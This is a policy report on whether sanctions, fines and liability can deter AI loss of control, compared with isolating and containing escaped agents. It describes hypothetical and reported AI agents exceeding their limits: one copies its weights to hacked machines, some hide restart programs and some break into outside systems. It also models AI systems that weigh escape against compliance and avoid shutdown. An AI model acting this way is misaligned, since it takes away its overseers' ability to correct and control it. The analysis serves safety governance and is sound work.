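# Sanctions and Technical Containment in International AI Institutions

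## What separates punishing a violator from containing an AI system?

Sanctions are penalties that states or international bodies impose on someone who breaks a rule, either to punish the breach or to pressure the violator to comply. They include fines, trade restrictions and the loss of membership rights. Most international agreements on dangerous technology ultimately depend on them. States promise not to build or do a certain thing, inspectors and intelligence services look for cheating, and the other states impose consequences on any that cheat. Such rules form a misuse regime, in which the violator is assumed to be a state or a person who deliberately uses a technology for a forbidden purpose.

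Artificial intelligence (AI) fits that pattern only in part. A government can break a promise about AI, as it can one about nerve gas. But an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision, can also act against the people who run it. The agent has signed no agreement and owns no property that a penalty could take away. What would an international institution need to find and stop such a system, and how much could penalties help?

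### Two cases

Suppose a treaty forbids states from training very large AI models without inspection. One member sets up a hidden project in a military data centre and buys the chips through front companies.

Suppose every government keeps its word. A company (the operator) is testing an AI agent on a long programming task inside a closed network. The agent finds a flaw in the network, copies its model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) to rented and hacked computers in several countries, and keeps running there. Nobody at the company asked for this or can switch off the outside copies.

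| | The secret state project | The escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the violator? | A government, with the firms and officials who work for it | Software that is party to no treaty; its operator may be careless but did not want the escape |
| What can it lose? | Trade, chips, energy, data centres, standing with other states | No trade, territory or reputation; at most its running copies |
| Who can stop it? | The government itself; outsiders mostly by changing its mind | Whoever controls the computers: cloud companies, device owners, the states where the machines stand |
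| How much time is there? | Usually months or years | Perhaps hours or days before the copies spread |

A sanction is meant to make a violator decide to stop. A state running a secret AI project has much to lose, and a minister can end the project. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists the energy supply of large data centres, the buildings themselves and access to advanced chips as things that rivals could threaten. She adds that the target of a threat may be a private firm rather than a government. But no one can stop an escaped AI agent just by deciding to. Even if a regulator's fines made the company want to stop the agent, the agent's copies would keep running.

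It is harder to estimate how much time responders would have to contain a system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system already runs independently but has no spare infrastructure and still depends on computers that responders can identify. The paper does not estimate how long this window lasts. Participants at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic expect a slower process for small models that copy themselves across household devices. They think the number of copies might double over a matter of days, with no central point to shut off, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic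 warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*. If a doubling took three days, one copy would become about a thousand within a month.

That is not long, given how late people sometimes notice a problem. Anthropic has said that a false tip one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, a delay cited in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A false tip is far less serious than an escape, but the example shows that weeks can pass before anyone notices what a model has done.

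AI agents have broken into outside systems and broken out of test environments. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes both from full escape, which he considers "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

### Loss of control and control incidents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. On the first day, when the imagined agent runs on three rented servers whose owners can be reached, nobody controls it, but regaining control would be easy, so it does not yet meet the definition. A month later, when it runs on thousands of machines, it may well meet it. A quick response can therefore keep an escape from becoming a loss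 of control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions of loss of control in use and found no agreement. One US Senate bill includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which would include many ordinary malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it includes cases where people hand over control passively and gradually. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: "deviation" for harm that is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great harm that people can still contain at some expense, and "strict" loss of control for outcomes as permanent as human extinction.

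These choices determine what an agency would be for. A response team could do nothing in a strict loss of control, and little about a society that slowly delegates its decisions to machines. It would be useful when recovery is difficult but possible. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on this distinction, with response plans for scenarios where recovery is "extremely costly" and advance hardening of infrastructure against those where it is "impossible."

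Lesser events can be called "control incidents", a shortened form of a term that three US agencies introduced in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "SI" stands for super intelligence, but a recent executive order tells US agencies to write it in place of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so the term doesn't indicate how capable the system is. The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and no human operator had ordered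 it, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

Under the agencies' definition, an action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An attacker might hide an order in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection), or tamper with the model beforehand so that a secret trigger makes it act as the attacker wants (a backdoor). If the agent then leaks a customer database, the agencies treat the leak as an instructed action, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident.

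The document does not state the reason, but one of its comparisons suggests it. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that obeys a hijacker has become a target, so the older cybersecurity category already covers it. That category poorly covered incidents with no attacker. Anthropic and Microsoft had both told NIST that existing incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

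The exclusion also happens to match the line between punishment and containment. A court can punish the person behind a prompt injection, if the police can find them, but the only person at fault for an AI system's uninstructed action, if there is one, is a careless operator.

In the TechRadar piece, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot for the organisations that such agents hit. The criticism is fair during the emergency itself. The victim suffers the same damage whether the agent was hijacked or strayed on its own, and in the first hour a responder may be unable to tell which happened. The distinction is more useful later, for assigning blame and working out what to repair.

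It also leaves an odd gap. Control incidents are generally a wider and milder category than loss of control, but someone who deliberately releases a self-copying agent has instructed it, so the release would not count as a control incident. It could still end in loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus lists deliberate release by humans among the possible routes.

Experts disagree about how likely this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It noted that some experts consider the scenario implausible, while others take human extinction seriously. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". On autonomous replication,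 the ability the escaped agent would need most, they had two studies with conflicting results and called the evidence "speculative". These grades measure the quality of the evidence, not probability, and cover only models available up to mid-2025. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's researchers think small models are months away from copying themselves across household devices. That is a developer's forecast, not a demonstration, but it concerns much newer systems, so it would be rash to plan around the older grades alone.

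### When a penalty deters

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterwards, such as a prison sentence for bank robbery. Deterrence by denial discourages the act by making it unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping the money in a safe that nobody can open before nine in the morning.

Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that a threat works only if the other side understands it, believes it, and sees that it threatens something it values. The threat must also come with reassurance, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply.

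For punishment, the core of the matter fits in one line. Let $G$ be what the violator gains by cheating, $P$ the penalty, and $p$ the probability that others catch and punish the cheat. Punishment deters when

$$p \times P > G$$

If the secret project is worth 10 to the state, on whatever scale it uses, and the penalty would be a loss of 100, then $p$ must exceed 10% to deter cheating. At 5%, the expected penalty is only 5, so the state still gains by cheating.

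The probability $p$ depends on whether inspectors discover the project and, as is easy to forget, whether other states then agree on a penalty. If the chance of discovery is 40% and the chance of agreement after discovery is 20%, $p$ is only 8%, and the state goes ahead despite the high risk of discovery. Better inspection would raise $p$, and so would punishing discovered violations more consistently.

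The formula assumes, as a simplification, that the state weighs its risks coolly and keeps its gain even when others punish it. If discovery also wipes out the gain, the threshold falls slightly, to 10/110 or about 9%. Against a state, denial adds to the deterrent effect of punishment by lowering the threshold further. If sabotage or a chip shortage halves the project's chance of success, the expected gain drops from 10 to 5, and the state breaks even at a 5% chance of punishment.

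If an escaped agent has nothing to lose, $P$ in the same formula is zero, and so is the left-hand side. Even an agency that was certain to catch every escape would deter none of them this way. Perhaps something else, such as a threat of deletion or retraining, could serve as a penalty, and experiments on models can test that. But the condition also assumes that the violator makes this calculation, and an agent that breaks out as a by-product of finishing its task may not.

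Denial can work by changing a violator's calculations, but it does not depend on them. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system assessing its chances of a takeover would face more uncertainty if societies had hardened their infrastructure and could credibly contain it. Whether or not he is right about how such systems would behave, a blocked network route stops the traffic, so an institution concerned with loss of control would prioritize barriers and response.

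### Isolation, containment and neutralisation

Operators isolate an AI agent before any incident by limiting what it can reach. For example, they can permit only a short list of network addresses, send all traffic through a monitored gateway, or run tests on machines they discard after a single use. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend all of these.

Containment begins once isolation has failed and the system has left its operator's control. It means stopping the system from spreading or acting further. In the imagined case, cloud companies would suspend the rented servers and network firms would block traffic between the copies. Gruetzemacher accepts that the system may survive at this stage, so long as it can no longer operate freely.

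Neutralisation removes the remaining copies, the stolen passwords and any hidden program that would restart the system. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift containment before this is complete, they will be back where they started. He describes an agent that has spread its weights across many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when the emergency measures are relaxed. He concedes that such a system might run extremely slowly, but the possibility makes a lack of network activity weak evidence that the system is gone.

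People use these words loosely. When NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen "containment" before agents resume work, they mostly mean the barriers around a system the operator still holds, which this report calls isolation.

Penalties affect the three tasks very unevenly. An operator that fears a heavy fine has a reason to build better isolation. A fine can't suspend a server or find a hidden copy, but every server is in some country and belongs to somebody, and those owners and governments have things to lose. Gruetzemacher observes that a system spread across borders will require either coordination between states or action that violates another state's sovereignty. If the host state, where the computers run, refuses to help, other states face the older problem of persuading or compelling a government. The two approaches may therefore complement each other, with technical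 teams dealing with the copies while the threat of sanctions puts pressure on anyone who obstructs them. They may also conflict, since an operator that expects punishment has a motive to keep quiet in the hours when a warning would be most useful.

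## What do sanctions achieve against states and developers?

Several proposals for an international AI body take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also pointed to it. Most states have promised in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons never to acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA inspects their nuclear sites and tracks their uranium and plutonium through checks it calls safeguards.

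The agency gathers and judges evidence but does not impose penalties itself. Wasil points out that what happens next depends on individual governments, especially the great powers.

### From inspection to penalty

Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute describes the agency's part of the process, and the United Nations (UN) Charter governs the rest.

1. Inspectors report any breach of a safeguards agreement to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states.
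2. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state is in "non-compliance". If so, it calls on the state to put things right at once.
3. The Board reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.
4. The Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions. It needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision.
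5. The state changes its conduct, or it doesn't.

The Board may take its steps one at a time or all together, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. The statute says the Board "shall" report a breach but sets no deadline, so the Board can find a state in breach, then delay the report and use the prospect of it as a threat.

The agency has some minor penalties. The Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. These measures hurt only a state that wants something from the agency. An AI institution that gave its members something valuable, such as access to a shared computing centre, would have more to withhold, and it could act without asking the Security Council.

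### Iran, 2002 to 2026

In December 2002, US television stations broadcast satellite photographs of nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in Iran, according to DW's *Chronology of the Iran Nuclear Standoff* (2006). The IAEA's chronology shows that the process then moved slowly. The Director General visited Iran in February 2003. That November, with no UN sanctions in force, Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors and, if taken far enough, material for bombs. It also signed an agreement that gave inspectors wider access. But by August 2005 Iran had resumed converting uranium, the stage before enrichment. The IAEA's Board had passed seven resolutions on Iran by the time it found the country non-compliant on 24 September 2005.

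The IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. The Council issued a statement in March, then in July demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment within a month. On 23 December 2006, four years after the photographs, it adopted resolution 1737, which imposed the first UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The resolution blocked trade in sensitive nuclear goods and froze the assets of people and organisations that supported the programme.

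The sanctions did not stop the enrichment. In about 2008 the UK government noted that Iran had not suspended it after four resolutions. The Council added more sanctions, and in July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events* records that the Council endorsed the deal on 20 July. Iran would scale back its programme and accept extensive inspections, and the UN sanctions would end once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps. The deal took effect in January 2016, nine years after the first sanctions and thirteen after the photographs.

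Wasil credits the UN sanctions with bringing about the negotiations, and they probably helped, but the United States and the European Union had also imposed much harsher restrictions on Iran's oil and banks. The powers also made concessions. The Council had demanded an end to all enrichment, but the deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, a limit cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

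The deal with Iran was still a valuable compromise. According to Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, it aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb if it ever decided to build one. In March 2018 the Director General told the Board that Iran was keeping its commitments under the deal. Two months later the United States withdrew and began to reimpose its own sanctions, arguing that the deal gave Iran too much and had weak inspections. Lonergan argues that a threat needs to come with reassurance. Here the reassurance failed, because the penalties came back even though Iran had met the agreed conditions. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% suitable for weapons.

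A separate dispute began in 2019 over traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024, and on 12 June 2025 it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). In the 2025 resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board accuses Iran of cleaning up suspect locations and giving inaccurate explanations, but postpones deciding the "timing and content" of a report to the Security Council.

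The IAEA Board took another fifteen months to report Iran to the UN Security Council. It put off the report several times to give Iran a chance to change course, as the UK government (2026) explained to other members. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. New sanctions were still unlikely, because Russia and China could veto them, as The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* notes.

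| Step | Dispute over Natanz and Arak | Dispute over undeclared uranium |
|---|---|---|
| It begins | December 2002 | 2019 |
| The Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| UN sanctions start | 23 December 2006 | 27 September 2025, by a separate route that Russia and China reject |
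| Iran changes its conduct | January 2016, when the deal takes effect | Not by mid-November 2026 |

UN sanctions returned a year before the Board's report through "snapback", an unusual mechanism in the 2015 deal. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto, which can ordinarily block sanctions, would instead bring them back. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the Greek news report Enikos' *ΟΗΑ*.

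Snapback made the decision quick, but UN sanctions also need states to apply them and someone to monitor compliance. Russia and China call the move illegal and say all the sanctions expired in October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted. They have blocked the committee that should supervise the sanctions, and it did not meet once in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. On 17 September 2026 they also vetoed an extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor compliance. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reports that eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour. Western governments hold that the sanctions remain legally binding, but no UN panel monitors them.

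War has meanwhile damaged the inspections. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's finding, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks and withdrew its inspectors. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. An IAEA report printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) describes these events. The Security Council discussed the new referral on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later the Director General said that Iran had given no information about its declared nuclear material since the June 2025 war, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material*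 (2026).

For only a little over two of those almost 24 years, then, from January 2016 to May 2018, Iran kept to agreed limits and the other side kept the main sanctions lifted. A lack of information about Iran was not the main obstacle. Brundage, writing during one of the bombing campaigns, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Some strategists want governments to threaten a rival's AI projects with sabotage in much the same way.

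Timing matters even more for AI. Brundage thinks it is at least plausible that a dangerous change to an AI system could take hours or minutes, though he adds that nobody knows and that the most dangerous work may need months. If penalties came as slowly as the first Iran sanctions, even a year-long secret AI project would finish three years before they arrived. An AI treaty that relied on sanctions would therefore need something like snapback, where states agree on penalties in advance and the penalties start unless a majority stops them.

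### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works much like the IAEA. It checks that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention and depends on the Security Council to deal with serious breaches. Wasil notes that the OPCW can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator within 12 hours of giving notice.

The OPCW has had less success with punishment. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights, including its vote, for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could do little more alone, and Russia, Syria's ally, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Losing the vote probably mattered little to the Syrian government, which was fighting a civil war and was already under heavy Western sanctions.

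The process barely started against Russia itself. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. It imposed its own sanctions, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council. But when Wasil wrote in November 2024, the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the allegations. Even a formal finding would have gone to the Security Council, where Russia holds a veto.

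This precedent is a problem for AI because the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, are both permanent members of the Security Council and can veto sanctions. A treaty that referred violations to the Council could punish a small state for hiding a data centre, provided no permanent member protected it. The two countries most able to build a dangerous system would be exempt in practice, and only each other or their own laws could restrain them.

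### Do treaties need punishment at all?

The cases of Iran and Syria are famous because they went badly. Most treaties attract less attention, and the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their promises most of the time. They reasoned that governments negotiate treaties that suit them, and that officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to reopen the question repeatedly.

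On this view, deliberate cheating is uncommon. Most breaches come from vague wording, or from a government that lacks the money, staff or control over its citizens to do what it promised. Sometimes a change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Punishing such a state achieves little, since it would comply if it could. Chayes and Chayes preferred to "manage" compliance through regular reporting, technical help and talks about what unclear rules mean. They also thought sanctions were an unreliable tool because they are too costly for the states that impose them.

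George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), accepting that compliance was high but doubting the explanation. States will obey a treaty without any threat if it requires roughly what they would have done anyway, so a high compliance rate is little evidence of what would happen under a more demanding treaty. They called an agreement "deep" to the extent that it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements need stronger punishments because a state can gain more by cheating while the others comply.

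Deeper rules increase $G$ in the condition $p \times P > G$. Suppose the penalty $P$ is 100. If a state gains 1 by breaking a shallow rule, the rule will hold as long as the probability $p$ that others catch and punish cheating is just over 1%. If the state gains 50 by breaking a deeper rule, $p$ must be above 50%. The IAEA and the Security Council together have come nowhere near that probability in Iran's case.

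The nuclear record fits both theories. By 2022 there had been only six cases of safeguards non-compliance, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP 2022). Chayes and Chayes could point to this small number as a success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that the treaty was shallow for most members, who never wanted a bomb, and that the punishment was too weak for the few that did.

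It can be hard to tell whether even a single refusal is deliberate or due to incapacity. Cleaning up suspect sites looks deliberate. But in September 2026 Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that air strikes had made safe access for inspectors "materially impossible". A US envoy replied that Ukraine was a worse war zone and that IAEA inspectors had worked there throughout. Both claims are probably partly true, but no inspection can settle how much, and in the end the members of the Board voted.

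How much sanctions matter for an AI treaty depends largely on what the treaty requires. Brundage points out that people generally don't want AI to go rogue. A rule that operators must isolate their agents during tests therefore serves the operators too, and many breaches would come from inexperience or from disagreement about what counts as isolation. Agreed definitions, shared test methods and trained staff would prevent more of these breaches than threats would. A cap on the size of new AI models demands much more of governments, since each may believe that the winner of the race will gain a lasting advantage.

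Competition can also turn a shallow rule into a deep one. If careful isolation delays a product by six months, a company that wants isolation in principle may still skip it. Brundage gives the similar example of a company that disables a safety feature because it slows down an effort to automate AI research, and he expects outsiders to find this very difficult to detect. In the formula, $G$ is then large and $p$ is small, which is the worst combination for a rule that relies on punishment.

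### Fines and liability before an escape

The best argument for using penalties to prevent loss of control is that they can influence the people who train a model, connect it to a network, or fund that work. These people have money or careers to lose, so the threat of a penalty can persuade them to be more careful when precautions are easiest to take, even if it has no effect on the model itself.

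The argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a company can spend €300 million on better isolation. Without it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this year that an agent escapes and causes €2 trillion of harm. With it, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000. The spending then prevents an average of €1 billion of harm:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1000} - \frac{1}{2000}\right) \times €2\ \text{trillion} = €1\ \text{billion}$$

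Society should want the company to spend the money, but the company may not want to, since strangers would suffer most of the harm. If the law made it liable for all the damage it caused, the company itself would expect to save the €1 billion, and it would pay for the isolation out of self-interest. The government would not need to know which kind of isolation works best.

Fines, by contrast, punish the breach of a duty whether or not any harm follows. The main example for general-purpose AI models is the European Union's AI Act. It requires providers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently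 breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model for evaluation. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026 and can also restrict a model.

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 3% fine is €1.5 billion. If skipping the isolation would save the company €300 million, the fine deters it as long as the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 20%. That is a demanding standard, but an inspector can look for missing isolation in any year, whether or not a disaster has happened.

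The United States chose another approach in September 2026. President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal penalty, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

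Chayes and Chayes would approve of parts of the accord, because an auditor can discover honest mistakes and a company that has publicly promised good controls may be embarrassed to lack them. US consumer protection law might also penalize a company that misled its customers about keeping the promise, but for the deception rather than for poor isolation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect companies to keep these promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. If an auditor recommends a three-month delay when a competitor is about to release its own model, the company's lawyers can warn only of bad publicity under the accord, whereas under the European Act they can put a figure on the cost of ignoring a safety duty.

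### Where penalties on developers fall short

The €2 trillion in the example exceeds what almost any company could pay. A developer worth €200 billion would go bankrupt after losing that much, and any further damage would cost it nothing. Its expected saving from better isolation therefore drops from €1 billion to €100 million, less than the €300 million price, so a purely self-interested company would skip the precaution even under full liability. The economist Steven Shavell explained this problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and concluded that the state has reason to regulate conduct in advance where injurers could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit.

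Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap, because an insurer that stands to lose money may insist on precautions. But no insurer could cover a global catastrophe, and nobody would collect damages after human extinction. The European fine avoids part of this problem, since a solvent company can pay 3% of its turnover long before any disaster. But the fine is capped. If skipping the isolation also gets a product to market early and earns the company an extra €3 billion, a €1.5 billion fine is too small to deter it, even if the Commission catches every offender.

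Penalties also depend on the developer having some idea of the risk. Suppose the company in the example could pay in full but believed the danger was a hundred times smaller than it is. It would value the extra isolation at €10 million and decline in good faith to buy it. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all, so an error of that size is easy to imagine. Shavell also considered such errors a reason for regulation, provided the regulator knows more about the danger than the company does.

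Regulators often may not know enough about an AI model to judge its dangers, because developers usually understand their own models best. A regulator can still fine a company for failing to look for dangers, as under the European duty to evaluate models, and the required tests may reveal problems the company would have preferred not to know about. But if nobody has yet invented a test that would reveal a danger, a heavier fine won't produce one, though research funding might.

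The AI Act also has little or no effect on some developers. It does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a secret project in a military data centre. It also poses little threat to a company that does no business in Europe. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it also requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that arise from a model's development, so lawyers could dispute which rule governs an agent that escapes during a test.

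Once an AI system has escaped, a fine for the escape can only make other developers more careful, and fear of the fine may make the operator slower to warn others. Penalties for obstructing the response make more sense at this stage. The operator has the system's activity logs and knows which accounts it used, and a cloud company can suspend the servers where copies are running. Either might hesitate for commercial reasons, but a fine that grows with every hour of delay would give them a reason to act that day.

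## Can an AI system be deterred or punished?

Fines and liability affect the people around an AI system. It is less clear whether a threat could influence the system itself. An escaped agent has no bank account or reputation to lose, but it needs computers to run on, and responders can take those away.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on controlling the options open to advanced AI systems, treats the matter as a comparison. A system goes rogue when its best rogue option beats its best option within the rules. Let $s$ be the chance that an escape succeeds, $G$ what the system gains if it does, $F$ what it has left if the attempt fails, and $C$ what it gets by complying. Escape then pays when

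$$s \times G + (1-s) \times F > C$$

Suppose $G$ is 80, $F$ is 0 and $C$ is 20. Escape is the better option for the system once its chance of success, $s$, exceeds 25%. A punishment that lowers $F$ to −40 raises that threshold to 50%, and so does a reward that raises $C$ to 40. Better barriers don't change the threshold, but they reduce $s$ to below it.

Here, "gain" means whatever outcomes training has disposed the system to bring about, and does not imply that the system has feelings. Like the earlier condition for punishment, the formula does not cover agents that break out as a by-product of finishing a task.

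### What a threat needs

Lonergan's conditions for an effective threat were understanding, value, belief and reassurance. *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's checklist for deterrence between states, adds that the side making the threat must be able to monitor whether the other side crosses the limit it has set.

The easiest condition to meet is that the agent understands the threat. A language model can read a threat in its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. After an escape, nobody controls what the agent reads, though an agent that follows the news would come across a public warning. The agent would also have to recognise that its own conduct is forbidden. An agent that uses a password it happens to find to finish a programming job may never classify that as breaking out.

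Knowing what a system values is harder, because nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) avoid part of this problem with their resource constraint thesis, which holds that money, energy and computing power help an AI agent reach whatever goal it has, and that it can't run at all without computing power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result in a mathematical model, where a misaligned AI (one whose objective does not match human values) would try to avoid shutdown under almost any objective. A threat to take away computers could therefore matter even to a system with no fear of death. The threat matters much less if the system can reach its goal before the shutdown, or if another copy can finish the work.

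An AI system may not believe a threat. Developers constantly test models in invented situations, so a model may mistake a real threat for another test. A capable system can also estimate the danger itself. If no government can trace it, announcing a 95% chance of capture won't deter it. Bluffs are therefore least useful against the most capable systems, and a believable threat requires real capacity to respond.

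Most threats against an AI system would fail on the last condition, reassurance. If a company is going to retire a model next month however the model behaves, threatening to shut it down gives it no further reason to comply. Gruetzemacher notes that systems that know they will be replaced might take significant risks. In the *Formal Analysis* model, too, the point at which confronting humans becomes better for the system than complying depends partly on how likely humans are to shut it down and how much weight it gives the future.

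A simple calculation shows how much the risk of shutdown can reduce the value of complying. Suppose a system that complies gains 1 point for each month it runs, and gives each month 99% of the weight of the month before. If it is never shut down, complying is worth 100 points. With a 10% chance of shutdown after each month, complying is worth only about 9. Operators need to be free to switch a system off at any time, which is among the most basic safety measures, but this freedom makes it hard to promise the system anything for good behaviour.

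### Which copy would a court punish?

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and send out a cluster of cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because one of the AIs involved has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the build that approved the connection. Penalising the wrong AI would give the responsible one no reason to behave differently.

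The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which picks out lasting AI actors with coherent goals of their own. A threat against an AI system would need thick identification, but a registration number provides only the thin kind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that if a platform punishes an agent's ID, somebody can start a new instance under a new ID and commit the same crime again.

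Copying also weakens the threat of deletion. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and responders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. Their chance of finding all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. If any surviving copy would serve the system's goal equally well, the system risks very little.

Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents something to lose through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and only an agent holding its digital certificate could act for it. If the A-corp harmed someone, paying damages would shrink the resources its AI managers need for their goals. The managers would therefore have reason to take precautions and to share control only with agents that share their goals, and A-corps that chose badly would run out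 of money.

This could work for AI agents that do business in the open. An agent running on hacked computers could keep running without a certificate, although it would struggle to sign a lease or take out a loan. Property that gives an AI system something to lose could also fund its escape.

Penalties might have an effect even if no AI system ever weighed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population in which some AIs leave a share of their resources, $x_a$, to humans while misaligned variants leave nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and remove a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. The variant spreads only if

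$$\sigma \times q < x_a$$

If well-disposed AIs give up 10% of their resources, while monitors catch 40% of misaligned variants and take half the resources of each one caught, misaligned variants lose 20% on average and die out. This happens even if no variant fears the monitors. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection weakens as misalignment spreads. With these numbers, misaligned variants then disappear if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. This result comes from a model that isn't based on data, but it is a good reason not to let a population of AI agents police itself.

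### Models told that someone might check

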